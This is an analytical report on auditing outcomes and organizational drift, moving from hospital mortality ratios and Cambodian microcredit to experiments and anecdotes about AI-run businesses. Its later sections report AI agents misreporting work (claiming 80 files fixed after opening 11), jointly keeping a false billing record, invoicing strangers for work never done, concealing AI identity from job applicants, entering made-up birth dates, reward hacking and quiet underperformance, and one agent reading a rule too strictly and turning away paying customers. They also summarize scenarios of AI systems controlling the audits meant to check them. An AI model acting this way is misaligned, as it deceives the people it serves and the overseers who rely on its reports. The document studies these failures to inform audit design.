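Reading case records is no easy substitute. In 2015 the government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year across England. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, considered the method unsuitable for this, partly because it is hard to tell whether any one death was avoidable. The samples would also be small, since 2,000 reviews divided among 150 trusts is about 13 each. Among trusts with the average rate of avoidable deaths,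 62% would have none in their sample, as would 38% of trusts with twice that rate.

Hogan and colleagues' low figure may also understate the harm. A death with a 30% chance of being avoidable doesn't count towards it, and reviewers can only judge what staff wrote down. At Mid Staffordshire, staff kept poor records of what patients ate and drank, so a reviewer might not have known that someone had gone without water.

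### A reason to look

Defenders of the ratio can accept nearly all of this, and reply that a high ratio is a reason to examine a hospital but doesn't prove that its care is bad. The Healthcare Commission used mortality figures in this way. When an alert came in, its analysts considered whether errors in the data might have caused it, then asked the trust for an explanation, and many cases ended there. The Commission decided to investigate Mid Staffordshire because the trust's answers were weak and local people were complaining. It then established that the care was bad by visiting the wards, interviewing more than 300 people and reading the notes of 30 patients who had died.

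Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of hospitals have seriously poor emergency care, and that a ratio above 120 appears at 20% of those hospitals and 5% of the rest. A ratio that high is then four times as likely at a hospital with seriously poor care, so finding one raises the chance of such care from 5% to about 17%. A government that punished every hospital with a ratio above 120 would be wrong about five times in six, but a regulator could sensibly send two inspectors to each for a day.

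A normal ratio is much less informative. With the same figures, it lowers the chance of poor care only from 5% to about 4%, and 80% of the bad hospitals would have a normal ratio. This is the more serious weakness, because a hospital that has drifted without many extra deaths will never trigger a visit. The regulator needs other evidence, such as patient surveys, complaints and the views of staff. In 2006, only 27% of Mid Staffordshire's staff said they would be happy to receive care there, against 42% nationally.

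### Six trials of microcredit

Microcredit lenders promised to reduce poverty, which is harder to define than a death. It could mean higher incomes, steadier ones, or more choice about how to earn a living. Economists tested the promise with randomized trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In most of the trials, lenders offered loans in randomly chosen areas, and the other areas served as a comparison group. In Bosnia, the lender randomly approved some applicants it would normally have rejected.

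*Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) found that access to loans increased business activity and gave people more freedom in how they worked and spent, but found no evidence that it reduced poverty or raised living standards much. The paper calls the effects "modestly positive, but non-transformative". It also found little support for critics' claim that microcredit generally harmed borrowers.

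The trials tested whether lending works, not whether lenders had changed. A trial's main result is also an average, which can hide severe losses. Suppose 1,000 households take loans, 900 gain $60 each, and the other 100 lose $400 each because they have to sell land. Gains total $54,000 and losses total $40,000, so households are $14 better off on average. A researcher could accurately report a small positive effect even though 100 families had lost part of their livelihood. Researchers can look for such losses by studying how results vary between households, but rarer harms require larger samples.

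None of the six trials took place in Cambodia, which by 2022 was the third most credit-saturated country in the world. Adding a lender there is very different from adding one to an area with few lenders.

### The Cambodian borrowers' complaint

Most of Cambodia's large microfinance lenders began as charities in the 1990s and later became commercial banks. Average loan size is a rough sign of drift, and their average microfinance loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67% to 188% of national income per person. *"Micro" Finance in Cambodia* (Bliss, 2022), a study for the German government, found that at least some of the lenders had long since stopped treating poverty reduction as their main objective, although their "visions" still mentioned it.

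In February 2022, two Cambodian human rights groups filed a complaint on behalf of 18 borrowers with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) about six lenders. The CAO investigates harm connected with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private business. The IFC had investments in all six lenders, directly or through funds.

CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) records that fifteen of the borrowers said they had lost income after selling farmland or other productive assets to repay their debts. Ten said they had taken children out of school, all of whom had gone to work. All but one of the borrowers said loan officers had threatened them, for example with the police or with losing their homes. CAO concluded that these harms were related to IFC's failure to follow its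 own environmental and social policy.

IFC agreed that the alleged harms were serious but objected that the policy protects workers and surrounding communities, not the customers of the banks IFC invests in. It said it dealt with lending practices separately, through financial checks and advice. CAO replied that the policy does not exclude these customers and commits IFC to avoid placing the costs of development disproportionately on poor people.

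As with KPMG's judgment about Wells Fargo, both sides knew about the alleged harm and argued over whether it counted, which better measurement could not have settled. According to CAO's case file, *Cambodia*, on 23 June 2026 IFC's board approved management's own plan, which offers the 18 borrowers a review through the lenders' complaint systems with help from an independent consultant. Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes the board's statement that there had been "no policy noncompliance". CAO's head then resigned (Dooley, 2026, *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*).

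The case file listed the complaint as open in late June, with CAO monitoring IFC's support for the 18 borrowers. The World Bank plans to merge CAO with two other complaint bodies, which it says will make the process simpler for complainants. Accountability Counsel's policy director warns that the board's actions have increased existing fears of weaker oversight, according to an extract in the nonprofit's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). Another complaint, about the lender Amret, reached CAO in January, according to CAO's *Cambodia* (2026). In October, Cambodia's banking and microfinance associations promised better treatment of borrowers in difficulty, including case-by-case changes to their loans (Xinhua's *Cambodia's banking, microfinance associations pledge borrower protection amid rising household debt concerns*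 (2026)).

### What repayment rates and ratings missed

Lenders and their investors had long relied on repayment as a sign that loans were doing good. Cambodian lenders reported that less than 1% of loans defaulted. Bliss found that this figure was misleading, because many borrowers repaid by selling assets or taking out another loan. A bank's records would count a family that sold its rice field to repay as a good customer. Green, Chhom and colleagues (2023), in *The Underside of Microfinance*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews. Borrowers moved debt back and forth between banks and informal moneylenders to pay on time, so the repayment rate hid their trouble, and the pressure to keep it high made the trouble worse.

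Client-protection ratings should have reflected borrowers' experience more closely. Rating agencies assess whether a lender treats customers fairly, sets responsible prices and handles complaints. ACLEDA Bank (2017), one of the six lenders, announced that it had earned a client-protection certificate. Follow the Money's *Deaths Spotlight Dark Side of Europe-Backed Microloans in Cambodia* (2025) reports that four lenders, three of them named in the complaint, kept or renewed their certificates after reviews prompted by allegations of serious abuse. Some families said that pressure from loan officers had contributed to suicides. AMK, one of the four lenders, said it had investigated a death and found no pressure from its staff.

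The director of the agency that certified AMK had once sat on AMK's board. AMK and the agency said this did not influence the rating, and they may be right, but investors had no way to check. Since March 2024, the organization behind the rating standard has not supervised the agencies that use it.

CAO's investigators learned things from 18 borrowers that the ratings had missed, including how threats led to land sales. But people who complain are not typical, so their accounts can't show how common such harm is. To estimate that, Bliss surveyed 1,388 randomly chosen households, 770 of which had current loans. Borrowers said most loans had good effects, and only one household confirmed using child labour to deal with repayment problems.

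The survey and the complaint don't really contradict each other. If a severe harm affected one borrower in 1,000, a survey of 770 borrowers would have a 46% chance of finding no cases. Yet Follow the Money reports 3 million microloans in Cambodia, and one in 1,000 of those is 3,000 loans. A household survey also misses families who have left, and people told Bliss that some debtors ran away from their villages as a last resort. Bliss's interviews and group discussions, unlike the survey, turned up repeated accounts of children leaving school to work.

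### When the measure becomes the target

Even a good measure may not stay good once people's jobs depend on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it measures.

The NHS wanted every patient to leave the emergency department within four hours. To meet this target at Mid Staffordshire, managers moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor ailments. Staff also moved patients to a unit with no nurses assigned to it, in order to "stop the clock". These patients had left the department, so the waiting times could be correct. In Cambodia, Bliss found that loan officers could significantly increase their pay by securing good repayment and making new loans, which gave them a reason to press families hard to repay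 and then lend to them again.

Mortality ratios can be distorted too. In Dr Foster's ratio, patients recorded as receiving palliative care are counted as more likely to die, so a hospital can improve its score by recording more of its dying patients that way. Some of the added records will correct past omissions, which makes abuse hard to prove.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). When work is hard to judge, auditors tend to check an organization's systems for controlling it, and the organization learns to build systems that are easy to check. Audits then become rituals that reassure everyone. IFC's supervision in Cambodia fits this description well. CAO found that IFC generally confirmed that lenders had complaint procedures without examining whether the procedures worked. Some borrowers said lenders had used these procedures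 to intimidate them. Mid Staffordshire's own reviews of patient deaths seem to have been a similar ritual.

Campbell and Power describe real tendencies, but neither shows that measurement is hopeless. Mortality figures helped to expose Mid Staffordshire, even though the trust put much of its effort into explaining them away. Campbell's and Power's objections are better read as conditions that an outcome audit has to meet.

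One answer is to inspect without warning. The Healthcare Commission confirmed improvements in the emergency department through an unannounced visit, and its successor, the Care Quality Commission (2009), made several more such visits that September. A hospital expecting an inspector can tidy a ward but can't hire and train 40 nurses overnight. Unannounced visits work less well against a practice that staff can suspend as soon as an inspector walks in.

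Auditors can also vary when they measure. Suppose the city pays the placement firm for each person still employed after 12 months, and the firm persuades employers to keep 300 extra people until then and dismiss them a month later. At 12 months, 800 of the 2,000 people in the year 3 group, or 40%, would be working. At 14 months, an auditor would find only the original 500, or 25%. If the firm doesn't know whether the check will come at nine months or at 20, its cheapest strategy may be to find people jobs that last. Results from different months are harder to compare, however, so the auditor would have to apply the same check to a comparison group.

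Data held outside the organization offers stronger protection, though often for only part of the calculation. A newer English ratio, the summary hospital-level mortality indicator, uses national death records to also count people who die within 30 days of leaving hospital, so a trust can't improve its score by sending dying patients home. But the expected number of deaths still depends on diagnoses that the trust's own clerks enter.

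Sometimes the outside data doesn't exist. Cambodia's credit bureau records loans from banks and other formal lenders, but not what a family owes the village moneylender. Many land titles are informal certificates from local officials, and people trade them without telling the national land registry. An auditor who wanted to count forced land sales would have to go to the villages and ask people, including the neighbours of families who are no longer there.

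## Whether AI-run firms drift, and whether they report truthfully

The managers at Mid Staffordshire and the loan officers in Cambodia were people, so investigators could ask them what they had been trying to do. AI agents make the decisions at the placement firm, and nobody has long experience of how such a firm behaves. Researchers can draw on several scenarios of what might go wrong, some laboratory tests, and a few very small businesses that AI agents have run since 2025.

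### Four scenarios and what they assume about reports

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described drift across a whole society. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as safety. This difference matters more as AI systems take over more decisions. Christiano expects reports to become less truthful eventually, because a police force under pressure to lower complaints can do so by suppressing them and hiding its failures. The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while it suits them, and there he assumes that deception starts much earlier.

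Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a failure caused by the training objective, without assuming that the AI systems have a hidden aim. Developers train the systems to produce results that look good to people, and companies and governments hand over factories, investments and defence to them. When some result turns out only to have looked good, people add better sensors and audits, which works for a while. Eventually the systems become capable enough to control what the sensors and audits show, and the reports stop being honest.

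In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines a "production web" of companies that automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. Competition rewards those that put production first, and together they gradually use up resources that people need to live. This can happen without any company lying, and auditors learn little because the companies leave few records that a person can follow.

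*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes the kind of drift that depends least on dishonesty. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. Every company and ministry could publish accurate accounts while this happened.

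The placement firm is closest to the last two scenarios. One objection to these scenarios is that agents that truly served their owners or clients would warn them. If the firm's agents were trying to place people in lasting work, they would tell the council in year 2 that the jobs were ending in January. Critch would probably answer that a rival whose agents didn't stop to warn anyone could win the next contract. We can't tell from either argument how often agents in an organization lose sight of its purpose, so someone has to run the experiment.

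### Single agents and teams on twelve tasks

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents running on the same model. Its main results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have replaced.

Ten of the twelve tasks asked a consultancy for a plan to raise profits or cut costs. The researchers modelled each on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market share and higher margins. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. The team consisted of agents acting as managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told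 it to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

The other two tasks were about software. One was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, from a collection where false articles tended to get more. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

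An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, separately for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's constitution, its published specification of how Claude should behave. For the software, the researchers counted the false articles it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on what Shen and colleagues call ethics.

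Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, which explains some of the gap between them. Excluding refusals reduced the single agents' lead from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so 78% of it remained. On a request to make a social media service grow, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

The AI grader might have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The grader also scored single agents higher, with a somewhat larger gap (0.85 and 0.42). The crowdworkers were not specialists in ethics, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's (a correlation of 0.57).

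The transcripts suggest two causes, the first of which is the division of work. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to project revenue or search the web did not, and they tended to lose any constraint that wasn't written into their subtask. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly.

The second cause is that agents with concerns failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored these agents' emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system still approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Similarly, at NASA, top managers received the engineers' conclusion about the O-rings without most of the doubts.

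Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat. The gap didn't depend strongly on the structure, and the choice of model mattered much more.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. With the newer model, the gap between the single agent and the team nearly vanished on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both behaved better by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of the individual model can therefore fix the team's behavior, but an owner can't rely on that.

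OpenAI's models generally showed no gap between working alone and working in a team. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings. When the researchers graded it against OpenAI's published specification instead, differences appeared in only some scenarios. GPT-5-Mini was a poor test because its agents couldn't reliably follow instructions, such as the required format for an email.

The experiment measured adherence to a developer's specification. It didn't test whether the agents reported truthfully, and a team could have accurately described a harmful proposal. It also compared two ways of organizing agents at one moment rather than following a firm over time. The client had asked for profit, and by the grader's standard the teams delivered more of it, so they departed from Anthropic's purpose for Claude while serving the client's. Still, dividing up work could plausibly cause a firm to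 drift. If the placement firm's managing agent split "find people lasting work" into searching for vacancies, matching and invoicing, it could easily leave out the requirement that the work last.

### The chief executive that swapped discounts for refunds

A real shop produced a clearer conflict between an owner's purpose and an agent's decisions. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude named Claudius sell snacks and other goods to its staff. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Claudius lost money at first, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, the companies gave it better tools, stricter procedures and a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash.

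According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. Cash denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale.

Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved. With the invented starting figures below, the same changes would leave the shop worse off.

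| Concession | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounts of $3 | 100, costing $300 | 20, costing $60 |
| Free items worth $15 | 10, costing $150 | 5, costing $75 |
| Refunds of $15 | 10, costing $150 | 30, costing $450 |
| Store credits of $15 | 10, costing $150 | 20, costing $300 |
| **Total** | **$750** | **$885** |

An owner who had asked only about discounts would have been pleased, even though concessions had risen by 18%. The shop had recorded its refunds, so Anthropic could count them, and an auditor checking those records against customers' payments would have found nothing to object to.

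It is less clear whether this was drift. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The same generosity had caused losses in the first phase, so the agents may have kept the same operating goal and found another way to pursue it. Some of the extra refunds could also have come from higher sales and new locations. The shop did become more profitable. Anthropic credits this largely to better tools and procedures, and thinks it may have happened in spite of the chief executive, Cash. Cash was a poor supervisor because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

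The agents' reports to each other were less reliable than the shop's records. One of Cash's messages gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was really $12,350.80. The $63.55 error was harmless, but after talking through the night, the two agents were also congratulating each other on an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", a claim that anyone with the order book could have corrected.

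### A false billing record at Helios

*Project Vend*'s agents exaggerated in chat. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment in which agents left a false entry in a company's official records, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance at a simulated company called Helios Field Services. They had to deal with an outage at an important customer, whose contract set a time limit for repairs. Past that limit, Helios was supposed to open a review and a credit for the customer.

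The delay was caused partly by a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote only about "release timing". The engineering agent read this and left the decision out, and the operations agent then updated the work order from engineering's version. Each agent's summary suited its role. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without changing their account. The billing system still showed the clock as stopped, although the outage had run past the limit.

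A single agent given the same scenario kept the record accurate. Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference. Strange Loop Canon speculates that the agents stuck too closely to their job descriptions and that later agents didn't question what they had inherited.

The result shows that agents who seem honest can produce a false record together, but not how often this happens. In several earlier versions of the experiment, the record stayed accurate. Agents were careful when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie, and when serious evidence was visible early. They also did better when every role could read the same lasting memo, which would be a cheap precaution for a real firm. But real evidence often arrives late and in pieces, so the version that produced a false record may be more realistic.

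Strange Loop Canon calls the result drift because the agents' story moved away from the facts. Under this report's definitions it is a misstatement, and Helios's purpose might not have changed.

### Work that agents didn't finish

A single AI agent can also report falsely. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays an anecdote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. It opened 11, then reported all 80 as done, with a full written account. The anecdote is second-hand, but OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed very difficult or impossible tasks.

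Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, connects such behaviour with reward hacking, in which a model gets credit in the easiest way instead of doing what the user asked. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that people grading models' answers had favoured longer ones. Long answers are expensive, so developers pushed models to be concise, and if they push too far, a model may quietly do less.

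That kind of change can affect a customer who has changed nothing. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had stopped thinking deeply and was choosing the easiest actions. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. An AI-run firm that depends on an outside model could start doing worse work in the same way, even if its instructions, contract and accounts stayed the same.

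An agent could also do less than it can and report the result accurately. Suppose a company's coding agent fixes 20% of the known bugs in the billing software and 30% of equally difficult bugs in the website. If the agent reports both figures correctly, the owner may assume the billing bugs were harder to fix.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has run for longer and in public. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon's businesses generally have a lead agent in charge and other agents handling purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026).

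The shop's financial reporting is unusually open. Screens inside it show sales to the dollar, according to the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Anyone can see that the shop is missing its goal, but they can't tell from the figures whether Luna is pursuing profit badly or pursuing something else.

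Luna's own writing is mixed evidence of drift. In *On Running a Real Business*, written thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna described the real experiment as whether an AI could "build something that matters to a neighborhood", which isn't what Andon Labs had asked for. But Luna also wrote in the post that novelty won't sustain a three-year lease and that the shop must get its prices and stock right. The post reads like an attempt to win over sceptics, so it is poor evidence of how Luna decides what to order. The claim that "revenue is growing" was probably true, but readers can learn little from it about a shop that had been open for less than two weeks.

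Some of Luna's other statements are harder to defend. It told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," but Andon Labs holds the lease, put up the money and formally employs the staff. According to a summary of Andon's account on daily.dev, Luna also chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it thought telling them would make them harder to hire. Candidates would surely want to know that. Neither the ownership claim nor the omission would affect the sales figures on the screens.

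In the best example of drift at the shop, a small one, Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna gave warnings and extra training but took no action under the contract. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

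The shop's practice had drifted from its written policy without anyone deciding to relax it. People at NASA came to see damaged O-rings as acceptable, but Luna seems simply to have forgotten the policy. The fix was also much simpler, because the rule was still in Luna's files and one instruction to look for it was enough. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, though Luna's delay could also be seen as unusual patience.

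It is also unclear whose purpose the shop should be judged by. Andon Labs presents the shop as a way to document how AI agents fail in the real world. A shop that loses $40,000 may still serve that purpose well if the company learns a lot from it.

### Which of these a misstatement test would catch

The most obvious false records appeared in an experiment by Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents with real money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that they were blocked, so it invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and the seven businesses had no revenue.

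The table sets out what an auditor could compare in each case.

| Case | Records to compare | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's invoices | Invoices with replies from the supposed customers | Caught |
| 80 files reported as done | The agent's report with the log of files it opened | Caught |
| Helios's stopped clock | Billing record with the history of the outage | Caught |
| Invented coding agent | Reported fixes with the actual code | Nothing false to find |
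| Cash's refunds | Refund records with payments | Nothing false to find |
| Luna's forgotten policy | Timesheets with actual arrival times | Nothing false to find |
| Harmful proposals by teams | Proposals with the client's request | Nothing false to find |

The unopened files would have been very easy to catch. If an inspector picks two of the 80 at random and looks them up in the log, the chance that the agent had opened both is:

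(11 ÷ 80) × (10 ÷ 79) ≈ 0.017

So a check of two files would have exposed the report about 98% of the time, provided the agent couldn't edit the log.

Whether an audit would catch Qwen's invoices depends somewhat on the accounting method. If the firm counts revenue when it sends a bill, its books would show $12,431 that didn't exist, and an auditor would discover this by writing to the customers. If it counts revenue only when money arrives, its books would correctly show zero, and an auditor might have no reason to write to anyone, even though the firm had tried to cheat strangers.

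An auditor of Helios has to look beyond the billing system, which shows the wrong state for the clock. All five agents' later reports would support that false record, but the history of the outage would not. Because Helios owed the customer a credit, the error could also leave a debt out of the accounts.

The invented coding agent's reports are true, and nothing in them shows that it could have fixed 30% of the billing faults. To find out, an auditor could give the agent matched faults and change only the software they supposedly come from, much like the staged files for invented jobseekers at the placement firm. That takes a fair number of faults. Treating them as independent, the margin of error shrinks to the size of the ten-point gap when there are about 140 faults under each description:

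1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 140 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 140) ≈ 0.10

Nothing in the agent's reports would prompt the owner to pay for such a test.

### Fifteen businesses that all lost money

The real businesses in these experiments are tiny, and most do badly. On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which three leading models each devised and started five companies, with $1,000 for each company. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that every company lost money. The figures for individual businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to a loss of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

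| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time, because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. The business with the highest revenue, which printed funeral programmes, lost the most, at $503. Every number in the ranking is correct, but an investor who relied on it alone would choose the manager that had decided it was best not to do any business.

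The models also differed in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". How often an AI-run firm makes false statements may therefore depend heavily on which model its owner picks, just as the gap between teams and single agents depended on the model.

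The same skills look stronger in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average. In two real businesses, AI agents attracted few customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working phone app and spent 24 hours trying to grow it. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent named Mona makes fewer than ten sales most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, notes that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

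These failures look much more like incompetence than drift. A business has to serve its purpose for a while before it can drift from it, and 77 hours is a very short time for both. NASA recorded foam strikes for more than 20 years before one destroyed Columbia. The placement firm in the example found lasting work for 600 people in its first year, and none of these businesses has yet served its purpose that well for a year.
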